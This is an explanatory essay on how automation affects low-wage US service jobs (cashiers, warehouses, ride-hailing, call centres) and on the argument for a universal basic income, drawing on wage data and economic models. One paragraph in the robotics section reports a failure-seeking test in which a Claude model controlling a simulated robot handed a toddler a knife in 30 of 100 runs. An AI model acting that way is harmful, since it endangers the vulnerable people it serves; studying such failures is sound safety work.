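# Automation of low-wage service work, and whether the work that remains can provide dignity

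## The argument and its terms

Automation is the use of machines to do tasks that people did before. In shops, restaurants, warehouses and call centres, it includes self-checkout stands, ordering kiosks, robots that fetch and sort goods, and software that answers customers' questions. Most people who do these jobs earn little, and people have long debated what will happen to them and to the work that machines leave. One position is that machines will take over much low-wage service work, and that what remains will be badly paid and insecure. On this view, nobody can live with dignity on work like that, or on no work at all, so governments should pay everyone an income whether or not they have a job. The usual proposal is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every individual with no means test or work requirement.

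The argument starts with labour markets, then turns to what people need to live well and what a society owes them. A reader can accept either part without the other.

### Low-wage service work

Low-wage service work means jobs serving people or moving goods for pay well below the median, the wage that half of all workers exceed. It takes in checkout, food service, cleaning, care, warehouse and call-centre work, and some driving. In the United States the median was $24.51 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a release from the federal agency that measures jobs and pay. These are the nine largest occupations that fit the description:

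| Occupation | Jobs (millions) | Median hourly pay | Share of the overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.3 | $17.21 | 70% |
| Retail salespersons | 3.9 | $17.03 | 69% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.9 | $15.00 | 61% |
| Cashiers | 3.1 | $15.81 | 65% |
| Hand labourers and freight movers | 3.0 | $19.35 | 79% |
| Stockers and order fillers | 2.8 | $17.95 | 73% |
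| Customer service representatives | 2.6 | $21.53 | 88% |
| Waiters and waitresses | 2.3 | $16.94 | 69% |
| Janitors and cleaners | 2.2 | $17.71 | 72% |

Together they hold 28 million jobs, 18 percent of the 155.5 million that the Bureau counts. How many of these jobs are low-wage depends on the threshold. If it is two-thirds of the median, or $16.34 an hour, only cashiers and fast food workers fall below it. Customer service representatives, who include call-centre staff, are at the upper edge of the category. Only some driving jobs belong in it. Drivers of light trucks, such as delivery vans, earn $21.57 an hour. The 2.1 million drivers of heavy trucks earn $28.19, well above the median, so driverless heavy trucks threaten better-paid jobs than self-checkouts do.

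Annual pay figures overstate what many of these workers earn. The Bureau calculates yearly pay by multiplying hourly pay by 2,080 hours, which assumes full-time, year-round work. That gives the median cashier $32,880, but many cashiers work part-time, and one working 20 hours a week at the median hourly wage would earn about $16,400. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, such as drivers who work for apps as independent contractors, and people employed directly by private households, such as carers hired by families.

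### What can happen to one cashier

"Losing work to a machine" can mean several things, and official statistics record only some of them. Take a cashier who works 38 hours a week in a supermarket. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers* profile, her duties include greeting customers, scanning and bagging items, taking payment, processing returns, answering questions, checking the age of people who buy alcohol and counting the money in the register. She may also stock shelves or mop the floor. The job's exposure is the share of these tasks that a machine could do, and a job can stay highly exposed for years without changing.

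Now the store installs self-checkout stands. The customer and the machine handle scanning and payment, and the cashier spends her shift overseeing the stands and checking ages. This is task displacement. She still has her job, and her hours and pay may not have changed.

Suppose the manager then cuts her to 20 hours, though she wants full-time work. She is now underemployed, but the official count still includes her as employed because anyone who did any paid work in the survey week qualifies. She would appear in a separate category, "part time for economic reasons", which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put at 4.8 million people in October 2026. Underemployment also commonly means work below a person's training. A former paralegal who works full time at a till is underemployed in that sense, but none of these counts would show it.

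If the store abolishes the cashier's position, she loses her job, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Characteristics (CPS)* would class her as a "displaced worker". That category covers people who lost or left jobs because a company closed or moved, or had too little work for them, whatever the cause. In the debate over automation, displacement means only losses caused by machines, but it also includes lost tasks and hours and jobs that employers never fill. For example, the store could wait for the cashier to leave and not replace her. Nobody is dismissed, but there is one job fewer, and the loss falls on someone who would have applied for it.

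The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of cashiers to fall by 200,600 between 2025 and 2035, or about 20,000 a year. It also expects about 521,300 openings a year, all to replace cashiers who change occupation or leave the workforce. Shops as a group could therefore make the whole reduction by not replacing some of the cashiers who leave, although a particular shop might still dismiss some.

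Whether our cashier counts as unemployed depends on what she does next. The Bureau counts people as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for it, and had actively looked in the previous four weeks. People who expect to be recalled from a layoff count even if they haven't looked. If she starts a worse job the following Monday, she may never be counted as unemployed. If she stops looking because she thinks there is nothing for her, she leaves the labour force, and the Bureau calls her a discouraged worker. In October 2026, 7.1 million people were unemployed, 4.1 percent of the labour force, and another 6.0 million outside the labour force wanted a job.

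A broader rate, U-6, includes more of this. *The unemployment rate and beyond* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2008) defines it as adding to the unemployed everyone who works part time for economic reasons and everyone "marginally attached", meaning people who want and are available for work and have looked for it fairly recently. In October 2026 it was about 7.9 percent, nearly double the headline rate.

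The number of jobs and the unemployment rate can fall together. In November 2026 US payrolls shrank by 6,000, but the unemployment rate dropped to 4.0 percent because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because he thinks most people who want a job already have one. The fall in payrolls was also far too small to be statistically significant, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics sets the threshold for a monthly change at about 122,000. Neither the payroll figure nor the unemployment rate measures how many tasks machines took over that month.

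### Keynes and "technological unemployment"

The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" for this worry in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He tried the essay out on small audiences in 1928 and published it in October 1930, in the middle of a slump, though slumps were not its subject. In *Labour's Paradise Lost* (2012), Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky distinguishes technological unemployment from the joblessness caused by temporary economic breakdowns, which Keynes tackled in his *General Theory* of 1936.

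Keynes argued that technological unemployment arises when people discover ways of saving labour faster than "we can find new uses for labour". Whether automation leaves people idle therefore depends on how quickly new uses for labour appear, as well as on how much work is automated. Keynes thought the mismatch was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. He expected that people would then share the remaining work, perhaps in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

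Keynes dreaded the prospect of leisure. He cited the traditional epitaph of an old cleaning woman who looks forward to doing nothing for ever and ever, and remarked that leisure seems sweet to those who sweat for their bread "until they get it". He thought the rich of his day, who had incomes but no duties or ties, had mostly failed to use their freedom well. For ages to come, he wrote, "everybody will need to do some work if he is to be contented."

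Keynes doubted that money could replace everything a job provides, but he did not foresee a class of people left with the worst of the remaining work. He forecast how well off people would be on average and assumed that they would share the work widely. Today's advocates of an unconditional income instead expect the remaining work to fall to one class of people and to pay poorly.

### The five premises

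Set out step by step, the argument is this:

1. Machines take over low-wage service tasks.
2. Displaced workers compete for the work that remains.
3. What remains is low-paid and insecure.
4. Neither such work nor the lack of work can sustain dignity.
5. People therefore need an income that does not depend on a job.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, and evidence about jobs, wages and hours can support or undermine them. Premise 1 requires that workers actually be displaced, not just that their jobs be highly exposed to automation. Premise 2 depends on an unstated assumption that new jobs do not appear fast enough to absorb the people who need them. If they do, employers have to compete for workers and the conclusion no longer follows. Premise 3 combines two claims, that the jobs pay badly and that they are insecure, and either can be true without the other.

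Official forecasts cannot settle premise 2. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5.9 million more US jobs in 2035 than in 2025, but it assumes that the economy will be at full employment in 2035 and that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau acknowledges that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. The projections are useful for comparing occupations, but they are not evidence against mass unemployment, because they are based on the assumption that it will not occur.

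Premise 4 is mainly philosophical, because whether a job can sustain dignity depends on what dignity is. If it is a worth that every person has regardless of what they do, no job can give it or take it away. Under other definitions, such as being recognised by others as an equal who contributes, the answer also depends on how cleaners or jobless people live and how others treat them.

Premise 5 is really the conclusion, and it does not follow from the other four alone. It also needs the moral claim that a society owes its members protection from this outcome. And it needs the practical claim that cash would protect them better than alternatives such as higher wages or a job guarantee (a public promise of paid work to anyone who wants it).

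Premises 4 and 5 are also in tension. If life without work cannot sustain dignity, a monthly payment to someone without work does not obviously restore it. Supporters of a basic income can reasonably reply that poverty does the harm and that cash relieves poverty, but this concedes that people can have dignity without a job, which premise 4 denies. Alternatively, they can drop dignity from the conclusion and claim only that an income would prevent destitution, which is much easier to defend.

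### Two versions of the argument

People who make this argument often have different sequences of events in mind. In the service-first version, automation eliminates the service jobs themselves. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a survey of expert opinion for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Tawil (2026) gives the example of four cashiers replaced by four kiosks and one employee who oversees them. Output per worker rises and employment falls. Tawil says this is likely when demand is more or less fixed. Groceries are a reasonable example, since faster checkouts will not make people eat much more. Tawil compares this to hand-weaving in the early nineteenth century, when wages and employment both fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread.

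In the office-first version, machines take over desk work and the people who did it move down into service jobs. Tawil reports that those most alarmed about artificial intelligence expect it to replace white-collar labour first. They consider food service workers, among others, probably safe for now, partly because robots are hard to build and customers still prefer people in some roles. In this version, premise 1 is wrong as written and has to refer to office tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, the most of any major group, while healthcare support grows by 13.3 percent.

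Tawil is concerned that displaced workers may be badly placed to move into the jobs that survive. He does not go on to argue for crowding, in which pay falls because displaced workers compete for a limited number of remaining jobs. If they cannot move at all, former office workers become unemployed and service wages are unaffected. Crowding is most plausible where entry is easy. A cashier needs no formal qualification and at most a few weeks of training, so a redundant clerk can apply immediately, but the same clerk would need years of study to become a nurse. Median pay is about a quarter lower in food preparation and serving ($16.85 an hour) than in office and administrative support ($22.81).

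The two versions overlap. Call-centre staff are low-paid service workers, but the Bureau also classes them as office support, so software that answers calls fits both versions. Both can also happen at once and affect each other, since a supermarket with fewer tills can hire fewer former clerks. Wage and employment figures can help distinguish them. If machines are removing service jobs, employment and pay in those jobs should fall together. If office workers are moving in, pay should fall while employment holds steady or rises, and more of the new hires should have office experience.

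## Which low-wage service jobs machines are taking over

A machine displaces a worker only if it can do the task, it costs less than the worker, and an employer decides to install it. Estimates based only on the first condition tend to sound alarming. In the best-known, published in 2017, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. They put 47 percent of jobs at high risk, meaning a probability above 70 percent. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares those estimates with changes in jobs and wages between 2019 and 2024. Employment did worse in the high-risk and moderate-risk occupations than in the low-risk ones, so the ranking had some value. But wages rose in every risk group, and the occupations best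 suited to AI assistants gained jobs overall. The period also includes the pandemic, which emptied shops and restaurants for reasons unrelated to machines.

### What robots can do, and at what price

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by the company that makes the AI model Claude, considers what robots can do separately from what they cost. Its robot exposure index measures how much of each job existing robots can do, and it counts any autonomous machine that senses and acts as a robot. The researchers examined about 19,000 tasks in some 900 US occupations, according to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, an article for the South Korean news site iNews24. They weighted each task by the time workers spend on it and by the number of people in the occupation. They also grouped tasks by where robots can do them: only in a space built for robots, such as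 an assembly line; in a fairly orderly workplace, such as a warehouse; or in an unpredictable setting, such as a public road.

Physical tasks take up 46 percent of US working time. Robots can do about three-quarters of that work, or 34 percent of all working hours, though mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to robots, but nursing and general repair are not, because today's robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled settings. Anthropic found that the workers most exposed to robots are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid. Adding the tasks that language models can do brings the exposed share of working time to about 80 percent.

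Robots are cheaper than people for just 0.3 percent of job tasks. Across the 155.5 million US jobs in the official count, that is roughly the working time of 470,000 people. Packing is one of the few jobs where robots can compete on cost, and they can do 97 percent of it. Welding is more typical. A robot with a camera and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished work. 최 reports that automating those tasks as well would cost about five times as much as a person. Many service jobs also combine different tasks, so an employer who automates one part still has to pay somebody to do the rest.

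Low pay also gives some protection from automation, because a robot has to cost less than the wage it replaces. The title of a Fortune commentary, *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026), suggests how widely estimates of that cost vary. A robot at $35 an hour would cost more than the median wage in all nine of the large low-wage occupations, while one at $2 would undercut them all.

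Anthropic found, however, that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fared worse in jobs more exposed to robots than in other jobs.

### What could break the forty-year forecast

Robot prices have fallen by about 3 percent a year. If that continues, Anthropic expects robots to become competitive for 10 percent of job tasks in 40 years, when prices would be about 70 percent lower than today. A 20 percent fall, which would take around seven years, would raise the share of working time for which robots are competitive from 0.3 percent to only 0.8 percent.

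The date depends heavily on how fast prices fall. A 70 percent fall would take about 12 years if prices dropped by 10 percent a year, and less than six if they dropped by 20 percent. Mass production could cause a fall like that. *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026) reports that Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed to make a million humanoid robots a year. At full capacity, the line could make as many full-size humanoids in less than three days as all manufacturers sold in 2025. Palihapitiya is an investor, and a line designed for a million robots may produce far fewer. Still, a price trend from years when companies sold only a few thousand humanoids is weak evidence of what they will cost when companies sell millions.

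Travis Kalanick, whose company Atoms makes industrial AI, thinks humanoid robots suit small-scale tasks in places built for people, and that industry needs machines specialised for a single job. If he is right, cheap humanoids would matter more for kitchens and shops than for large warehouses.

Better software could also make the forecast wrong. Robots have improved slowly, and Anthropic estimates that each year they have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they couldn't do before. But until recently most robots relied on software built for narrow purposes. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes a newer approach in which a general language model operates a robot much as it would operate a computer. Researchers used to object that these models reacted too slowly and understood space and physical causes poorly, but Isola thinks those limits are starting to disappear.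 *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI's general-purpose model Astra has outperformed the best specialised models at handling objects. A robot that could do all of a worker's tasks would remove much of the extra cost in the welding example.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also found serious problems when they put Claude models in charge of a simulated robot. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to expose failures, so the figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a real home, but a care company could not use a robot with a record close to that. They also collected past predictions about household robots. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst thought the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected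 every household in the country to have one by 2020.

The forty-year figure is therefore only as reliable as its price assumption, and recent progress gives reason to expect faster change. Displacement could also exceed 0.3 percent because much of the automation in service work doesn't require robots. Examples include chatbots and self-checkout stands, where customers do the scanning.

### Checkout and ordering

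The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of cashier jobs to fall by 200,600, or 6 percent, by 2035, even though it expects retail sales to grow over the decade. The expected decline comes from self-checkout and from growth in online shopping, which can move work from stores to warehouses in other states.

Like the Bureau of Labor Statistics' other projections, this one assumes full employment and technological progress at its historical pace. According to the Bureau's statisticians, if AI sped up productivity growth by the same amount in every industry, their method would project higher output and exactly the same number of jobs. If productivity rose faster in shops than in hospitals, the method could project a shift of jobs from one to the other. But the statisticians have no data on how large such differences would be, so they leave them out. They adjust for particular technologies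 only when the evidence for a lasting change is convincing.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics defends this caution by arguing that technology has usually changed occupations gradually, which is reasonable for a baseline. But the 6 percent figure is not evidence that AI won't affect cashiers' jobs, because the calculation did not include a scenario with faster AI.

Some shops have cut back on self-checkout. In 2024 Target limited it to purchases of ten items or fewer in most of its US stores, and Dollar General, a discount chain, removed it from about 300 stores that were losing too much stock. Self-checkout saves wages, but it makes theft easier and still needs someone to supervise it. Petrol stations employ 19 percent of US cashiers, and a cashier working there alone at night also looks after the premises, which a scanner cannot do.

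Fast-food kiosks take orders and payments, but workers still have to cook the food, pack it and clean up. A restaurant that installs kiosks can cut staff, or it can move people from the counter to the kitchen and serve more customers, so the number of kiosks is not a measure of job cuts.

### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's plans show how an employer can automate many jobs without dismissing many people. Karen Weise's report *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs With Robots*, published in the New York Times in October 2025, drew on interviews and internal strategy documents. Amazon's automation team expected that by 2027 robots would replace the need for more than 160,000 additional US hires, saving about 30 cents on each item the company picked, packed and delivered. Executives had also told the board that they hoped robots would let Amazon avoid adding to its US workforce,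 even though they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. Without the robots, Amazon would need to hire more than 600,000 more people to meet that goal.

Amazon had already tested the idea in Shreveport, Louisiana, where a warehouse with about a thousand robots employed a quarter fewer workers than it would have needed without them. It planned to copy the design in about 40 other facilities, including some existing warehouses, by the end of 2027. According to the documents, Amazon expected its Stone Mountain warehouse, near Atlanta, to handle 10 percent more items with up to 1,200 fewer workers, out of roughly 4,000. Because warehouse workers change jobs often, Amazon could make that reduction by not replacing those who leave.

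Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one group's view, not the company's overall hiring strategy. It also said it planned to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season, but those jobs were mostly temporary, so they do not contradict a plan to hold down the permanent workforce. Its objection that one team's targets are not company policy is stronger. A robotics team has good reason to promise large savings, and the 600,000 figure is the difference between a plan and a hypothetical future without robots, which nobody can observe.

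If Amazon carried out the plan, official statistics might show very little, because its workforce would stay the same size and no one would count as a displaced worker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in transportation and warehousing to grow by 3.1 percent by 2035 because online shopping requires more shipments and deliveries. That forecast could be right even if Amazon carried out its plan, since employment in the industry can grow slightly while each parcel needs far less labour.

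Amazon has automated much more than one might expect from the 0.3 percent figure. Unlike a corner shop, it can build a warehouse around its robots and keep them busy on millions of similar parcels.

### Ride-hailing

Driving is the clearest case of robots working in public. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless taxis to anyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and to anyone in Los Angeles that November. Robotaxis take trips from Uber drivers rather than replacing them outright, so the drivers still on the road wait longer between passengers. A driver who completes two $12 trips an hour makes $24. If robotaxis carry one passenger in six and no driver leaves, that falls to $20, even though the pay for each trip stays the same. If enough drivers quit, the rest recover their earnings, but fewer people are driving.

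If drivers earned less in cities with robotaxis than in cities without them, that would not prove that robotaxis had lowered their pay. Robotaxi companies choose large, busy cities, where fares and the number of drivers may already be changing in unusual ways. Ride-hailing apps change their pay formulas, and more people sign up to drive when other work is scarce. Pay has also fallen where there were no robotaxis. Gridwise, which makes an app for drivers to track their income, found that Uber drivers' average weekly earnings across the United States fell by about 3 percent in 2024, when only a handful of American cities had a driverless service.

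Comparing how pay changes in both sets of cities when robotaxis arrive would account for lasting differences between the cities, but not for other changes that happened at the same time. Researchers could instead compare neighbourhoods just inside and outside a robotaxi company's service area. But drivers who lose trips on one side will look for them on the other, which would lower pay in both places and hide part of the effect.

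The measured effect of robotaxis on drivers' pay also depends on which hours are counted. California guarantees app drivers at least 120 percent of the local minimum wage for the time between accepting a trip and finishing it, but not for time spent waiting for a request. Robotaxis would lengthen these waits, so drivers could earn less per hour of work even if their pay per hour on a trip held steady. These losses would not appear in payroll statistics, because app drivers are not employees.

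In their early years, robotaxis attracted passengers despite higher fares than human-driven services. Obi, an app that compares fares, found in spring 2025 that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber. Some passengers evidently preferred a car without a driver enough to pay extra. If robotaxi fares fall below those of human drivers, past effects on driver pay will be a poor guide to future effects.

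### Call centres

Call-centre work is not physical, so the high cost of robots does not protect it from automation. Employers have tried using AI both to help agents and to replace them. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a study of a large call centre that gave its agents an AI assistant. Average productivity rose by 15 percent. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 percent more issues an hour, while highly skilled agents did not improve and the quality of their responses fell slightly.

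A tool that helps workers can still reduce the number of jobs. If the number of calls stays the same and each agent handles 15 percent more of them, the centre needs about 13 percent fewer agent hours. It would keep all its agents only if better service led customers to call more, or if the company won new business. The novices' gains also give the company less reason to pay for experience, because it can bring new agents up to speed quickly.

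Companies that replaced customer service agents outright have had mixed results. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The following year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. AI models have improved a great deal since then. The cause of a particular layoff is often unclear. Broady and colleagues note that when the clothing company H&M announced plans in February 2026 to lay off 181 workers at a Chicago call centre, it did not mention AI.

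In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of workers and found that exposure scores explain only part of the variation in AI use between occupations. In most occupations where AI is used, fewer than half of the workers use it.

### What payroll records show

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which the three Stanford economists updated in August 2026. They used anonymised records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do, then compared employment in each group after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

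There was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employment at the firms studied grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs (89 divided by 110 is 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

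The gap arose because firms were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than before. Employment fell most in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay had not changed in the same way.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these results. Trends in exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 18 percentage points. It shrank to about 9 when the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to about 8, no longer statistically significant, when they also allowed for interest rates and remote work.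 A slump in graduate hiring unrelated to AI could therefore produce much of the pattern, although the researchers found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree.

SIEPR reports that employment has fallen markedly among young customer service representatives, while the number of older ones has held steady or grown. Hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to weaken in 2022, however, when AI could do much less, and SIEPR considers rising interest rates a plausible explanation for that early decline. AI is a more credible cause from 2024 onwards. Nationally, unemployment has risen slightly less since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of workers (0.77 percentage points) than among the least exposed (0.85 points).

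The payroll study has large gaps in its coverage of low-wage service work. It leaves out part-time workers, which excludes many cashiers, and its sample has too few people in shops, hotels and restaurants. It also ranks jobs by exposure to language models, so a warehouse job that a robot could do may count as one of the least exposed. The finding of no economy-wide displacement is good evidence that AI had not caused mass job losses by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about whether machines had replaced cashiers and warehouse workers.

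### Whether minimum wages speed up automation

A higher minimum wage can push employers to buy machines, as its opponents often argue, because a machine that costs slightly more than a worker becomes the cheaper option when the worker's pay goes up. The size of this effect depends on how many machines are close to that point. A 25 percent pay rise changes the relative cost of a person and a robot about as much as a 20 percent cut in the robot's price. By Anthropic's estimates, then, even a 25 percent rise for every worker in the country would make robots competitive for less than 1 percent of working time. Kiosks and self-checkouts are much cheaper than robots, so a higher minimum wage is more likely to lead employers to choose them.

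Studies of past minimum-wage increases broadly fit this. Grace Lordan and David Neumark, in *People versus Machines* (2018), used US data from 1980 to 2015 to estimate that a one-dollar rise in the minimum wage reduced the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that were in automatable occupations by 0.43 percentage points. Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan, in *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), found losses in jobs built on routine mental tasks, such as cashiers' work, but not in routine manual jobs. The overall effect on employment was small because other low-wage jobs grew at the same time, but workers who had been in the shrinking jobs fell behind in pay.

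In *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), Doruk Cengiz and colleagues studied 138 state-level minimum wage increases between 1979 and 2016, and found that the total number of low-wage jobs had barely changed five years after an increase. This is compatible with some automation. Minimum wages seem to have changed which low-wage jobs people do more than how many there are, at least for increases of the size states had tried.

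In April 2024, California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy, in *Sectoral Wage Setting in California* (2024), found no job losses in the first months. But Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer, in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (2025), estimated that the state had about 18,000 fewer fast-food jobs than it would otherwise have had. Even if that estimate is right, it does not show that kiosks took those jobs. Restaurants also raised their prices, which could have reduced sales and the number of workers they needed.

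## Why displaced workers may end up in low-paid jobs

Few people who lose a job to a machine can afford to stay out of work for long. The second premise of the argument is that they compete for the jobs that remain, and part of the third is that those jobs pay badly. Both could be true without mass unemployment, which payroll records had not shown by mid-2026, and even while the economy as a whole grows richer.

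### How wages can fall while output rises

Economists often study this question with a task-based model. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe production as a set of tasks that either people or capital (machines and software) can do. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, accounting, transport and sales. When a machine takes over the weaving, people lose that task (the displacement effect). But shirts also become cheaper to make, so the company can sell more of them and needs more people for the tasks that machines can't do (the productivity effect). Wages rise if the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect and fall if it is smaller.

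In the simplest version of the model, the wage is

w = N × Y / L

where w is the wage, N is the share of tasks that people do, Y is total output and L is the number of workers. This version assumes that each task receives a fixed share of all spending, so people who do 60 percent of the tasks earn 60 percent of the income. Dividing that income by the number of workers gives the wage.

If 100 workers do 60 percent of the tasks in an economy that produces $6 million a year, and their share of income equals their share of tasks, they earn $3.6 million, or $36,000 each. Machines then take over a tenth of the workers' tasks, so their share falls to 54 percent. If output stayed the same, the wage would drop to $32,400. Output would have to rise by 11 percent for the wage to return to $36,000, because 0.60 divided by 0.54 is 1.11. If output rose by only 5 percent, the wage would be about $34,000.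 If it rose by 20 percent, the wage would be nearly $38,900, and workers would be better off even though their share of income had shrunk.

The rise in output depends on how much money the machines save. If the economy's stock of capital is fixed, machines that do these tasks for 30 percent less than people would raise output by only about 2 percent, and wages would fall by about 8 percent. To keep wages from falling, the machines would have to do the tasks for roughly a sixth of what people cost.

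Wages can recover later if companies invest in more capital, which raises output and so increases demand for the work people still do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a study of how wages might change as AI approaches the ability to do any human work, describes a race between automation and capital accumulation. The faster machines take over tasks, the more of its output a society has to invest to keep wages from falling.

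### Why replacing cheap labour saves little

Automating low-wage work is especially likely to reduce the demand for labour, because employers save less by replacing low-paid workers. The median cashier earns $15.81 an hour. A machine that does the same work for $14 an hour saves the shop $1.81 but eliminates $15.81 of a cashier's pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies", and argue that they threaten wages more than brilliant ones do. Their example, in 2019, was automated customer service, which had replaced human agents although people generally considered it poor. AI that handles calls well at a fraction of the cost would no longer fit the description. Self-checkout still fits it fairly well, since customers do much of the work.

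Automation saves employers more money where workers are scarce and expensive, and it is more likely to raise the demand for labour there. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this may be why automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose workforces are ageing rapidly, than in the United States.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) summarises a later study of US local labour markets, in which Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42 percent and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. In a place with 100,000 adults, 60,000 of them employed, 60 extra robots would mean about 200 fewer people in work. The study covered industrial robots, mostly in factories, so the estimate is a poor guide to the effects of kiosks or chatbots.

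### Whether new tasks make up for lost ones

If automation were the only kind of technological change, people would have fewer and fewer tasks to do. But technology also creates tasks, such as programming and maintaining computers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in the formula, new tasks for people raise N. During the mechanisation of US farming in the nineteenth century, labour's share of agricultural income fell from 33 percent to 17 percent in about twenty years, but overall demand for labour rose because factories and offices needed so many workers.

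Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much each effect contributed to the growth of total private-sector pay per head of the US population:

| Percent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total pay per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

New tasks almost exactly offset lost ones in the first period but made up for only half of them in the second, and total pay per head hardly grew after 2000. This is the best evidence for the second premise's unstated assumption that new work does not appear fast enough. However, weaker productivity growth accounts for 0.86 of the 1.17 points by which growth in total pay fell.

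The displacement figures also depend on the strong assumption that automation caused any fall in labour's share of an industry's income that changes in the cost of labour and capital could not explain. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred automation from these unexplained falls rather than observing machines taking over tasks. If companies became better able to raise prices or hold down pay, the method would count some of the resulting fall as automation too.

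### What an inflow of workers does to pay

The model above has only one kind of worker and one wage, so it cannot show which workers lose. Crowding explains how workers whose jobs are safe from automation can lose too.

Suppose displaced workers increase the supply of home health and personal care aides by 10 percent. The United States has about 4.3 million jobs for aides, at a median of $17.21 an hour, so this would add about 430,000 people. Employers will hire them all only if pay falls. The size of the fall depends on the elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which employers expand their workforce when pay drops by 1 percent.

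| Elasticity of labour demand | Approximate fall in pay | New hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | $13.77 |
| 1 | 10% | $15.49 |
| 2 | 5% | $16.35 |

With an elasticity of 1, employers spend the same total on wages and divide it among more people. That could happen where a state has a fixed budget for home care. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for much of this care. With an elasticity of 0.5, employers employ more people but spend less on wages in total. In all three cases, the existing aides take the same pay cut as the newcomers.

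A minimum wage limits the fall in pay, but some of the newcomers may then find no work. With a minimum of $15 an hour and an elasticity of 0.5, pay can fall by only 13 percent, so employers take on about 6 percent more aides instead of 10 percent. Roughly 275,000 of the 430,000 newcomers find jobs and 155,000 don't, unless employers divide the available hours among everyone. With an elasticity of 1 or 2, pay would stay above $15 and the minimum would have no effect. Employers with the power to hold pay down might respond to a minimum wage without cutting jobs.

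These calculations assume that demand for care stays the same while the workers arrive. If an ageing population needed 10 percent more care at the same time, employers could hire all 430,000 workers without cutting pay. Crowding therefore happens only if workers arrive faster than demand grows.

### Earlier moves into service work

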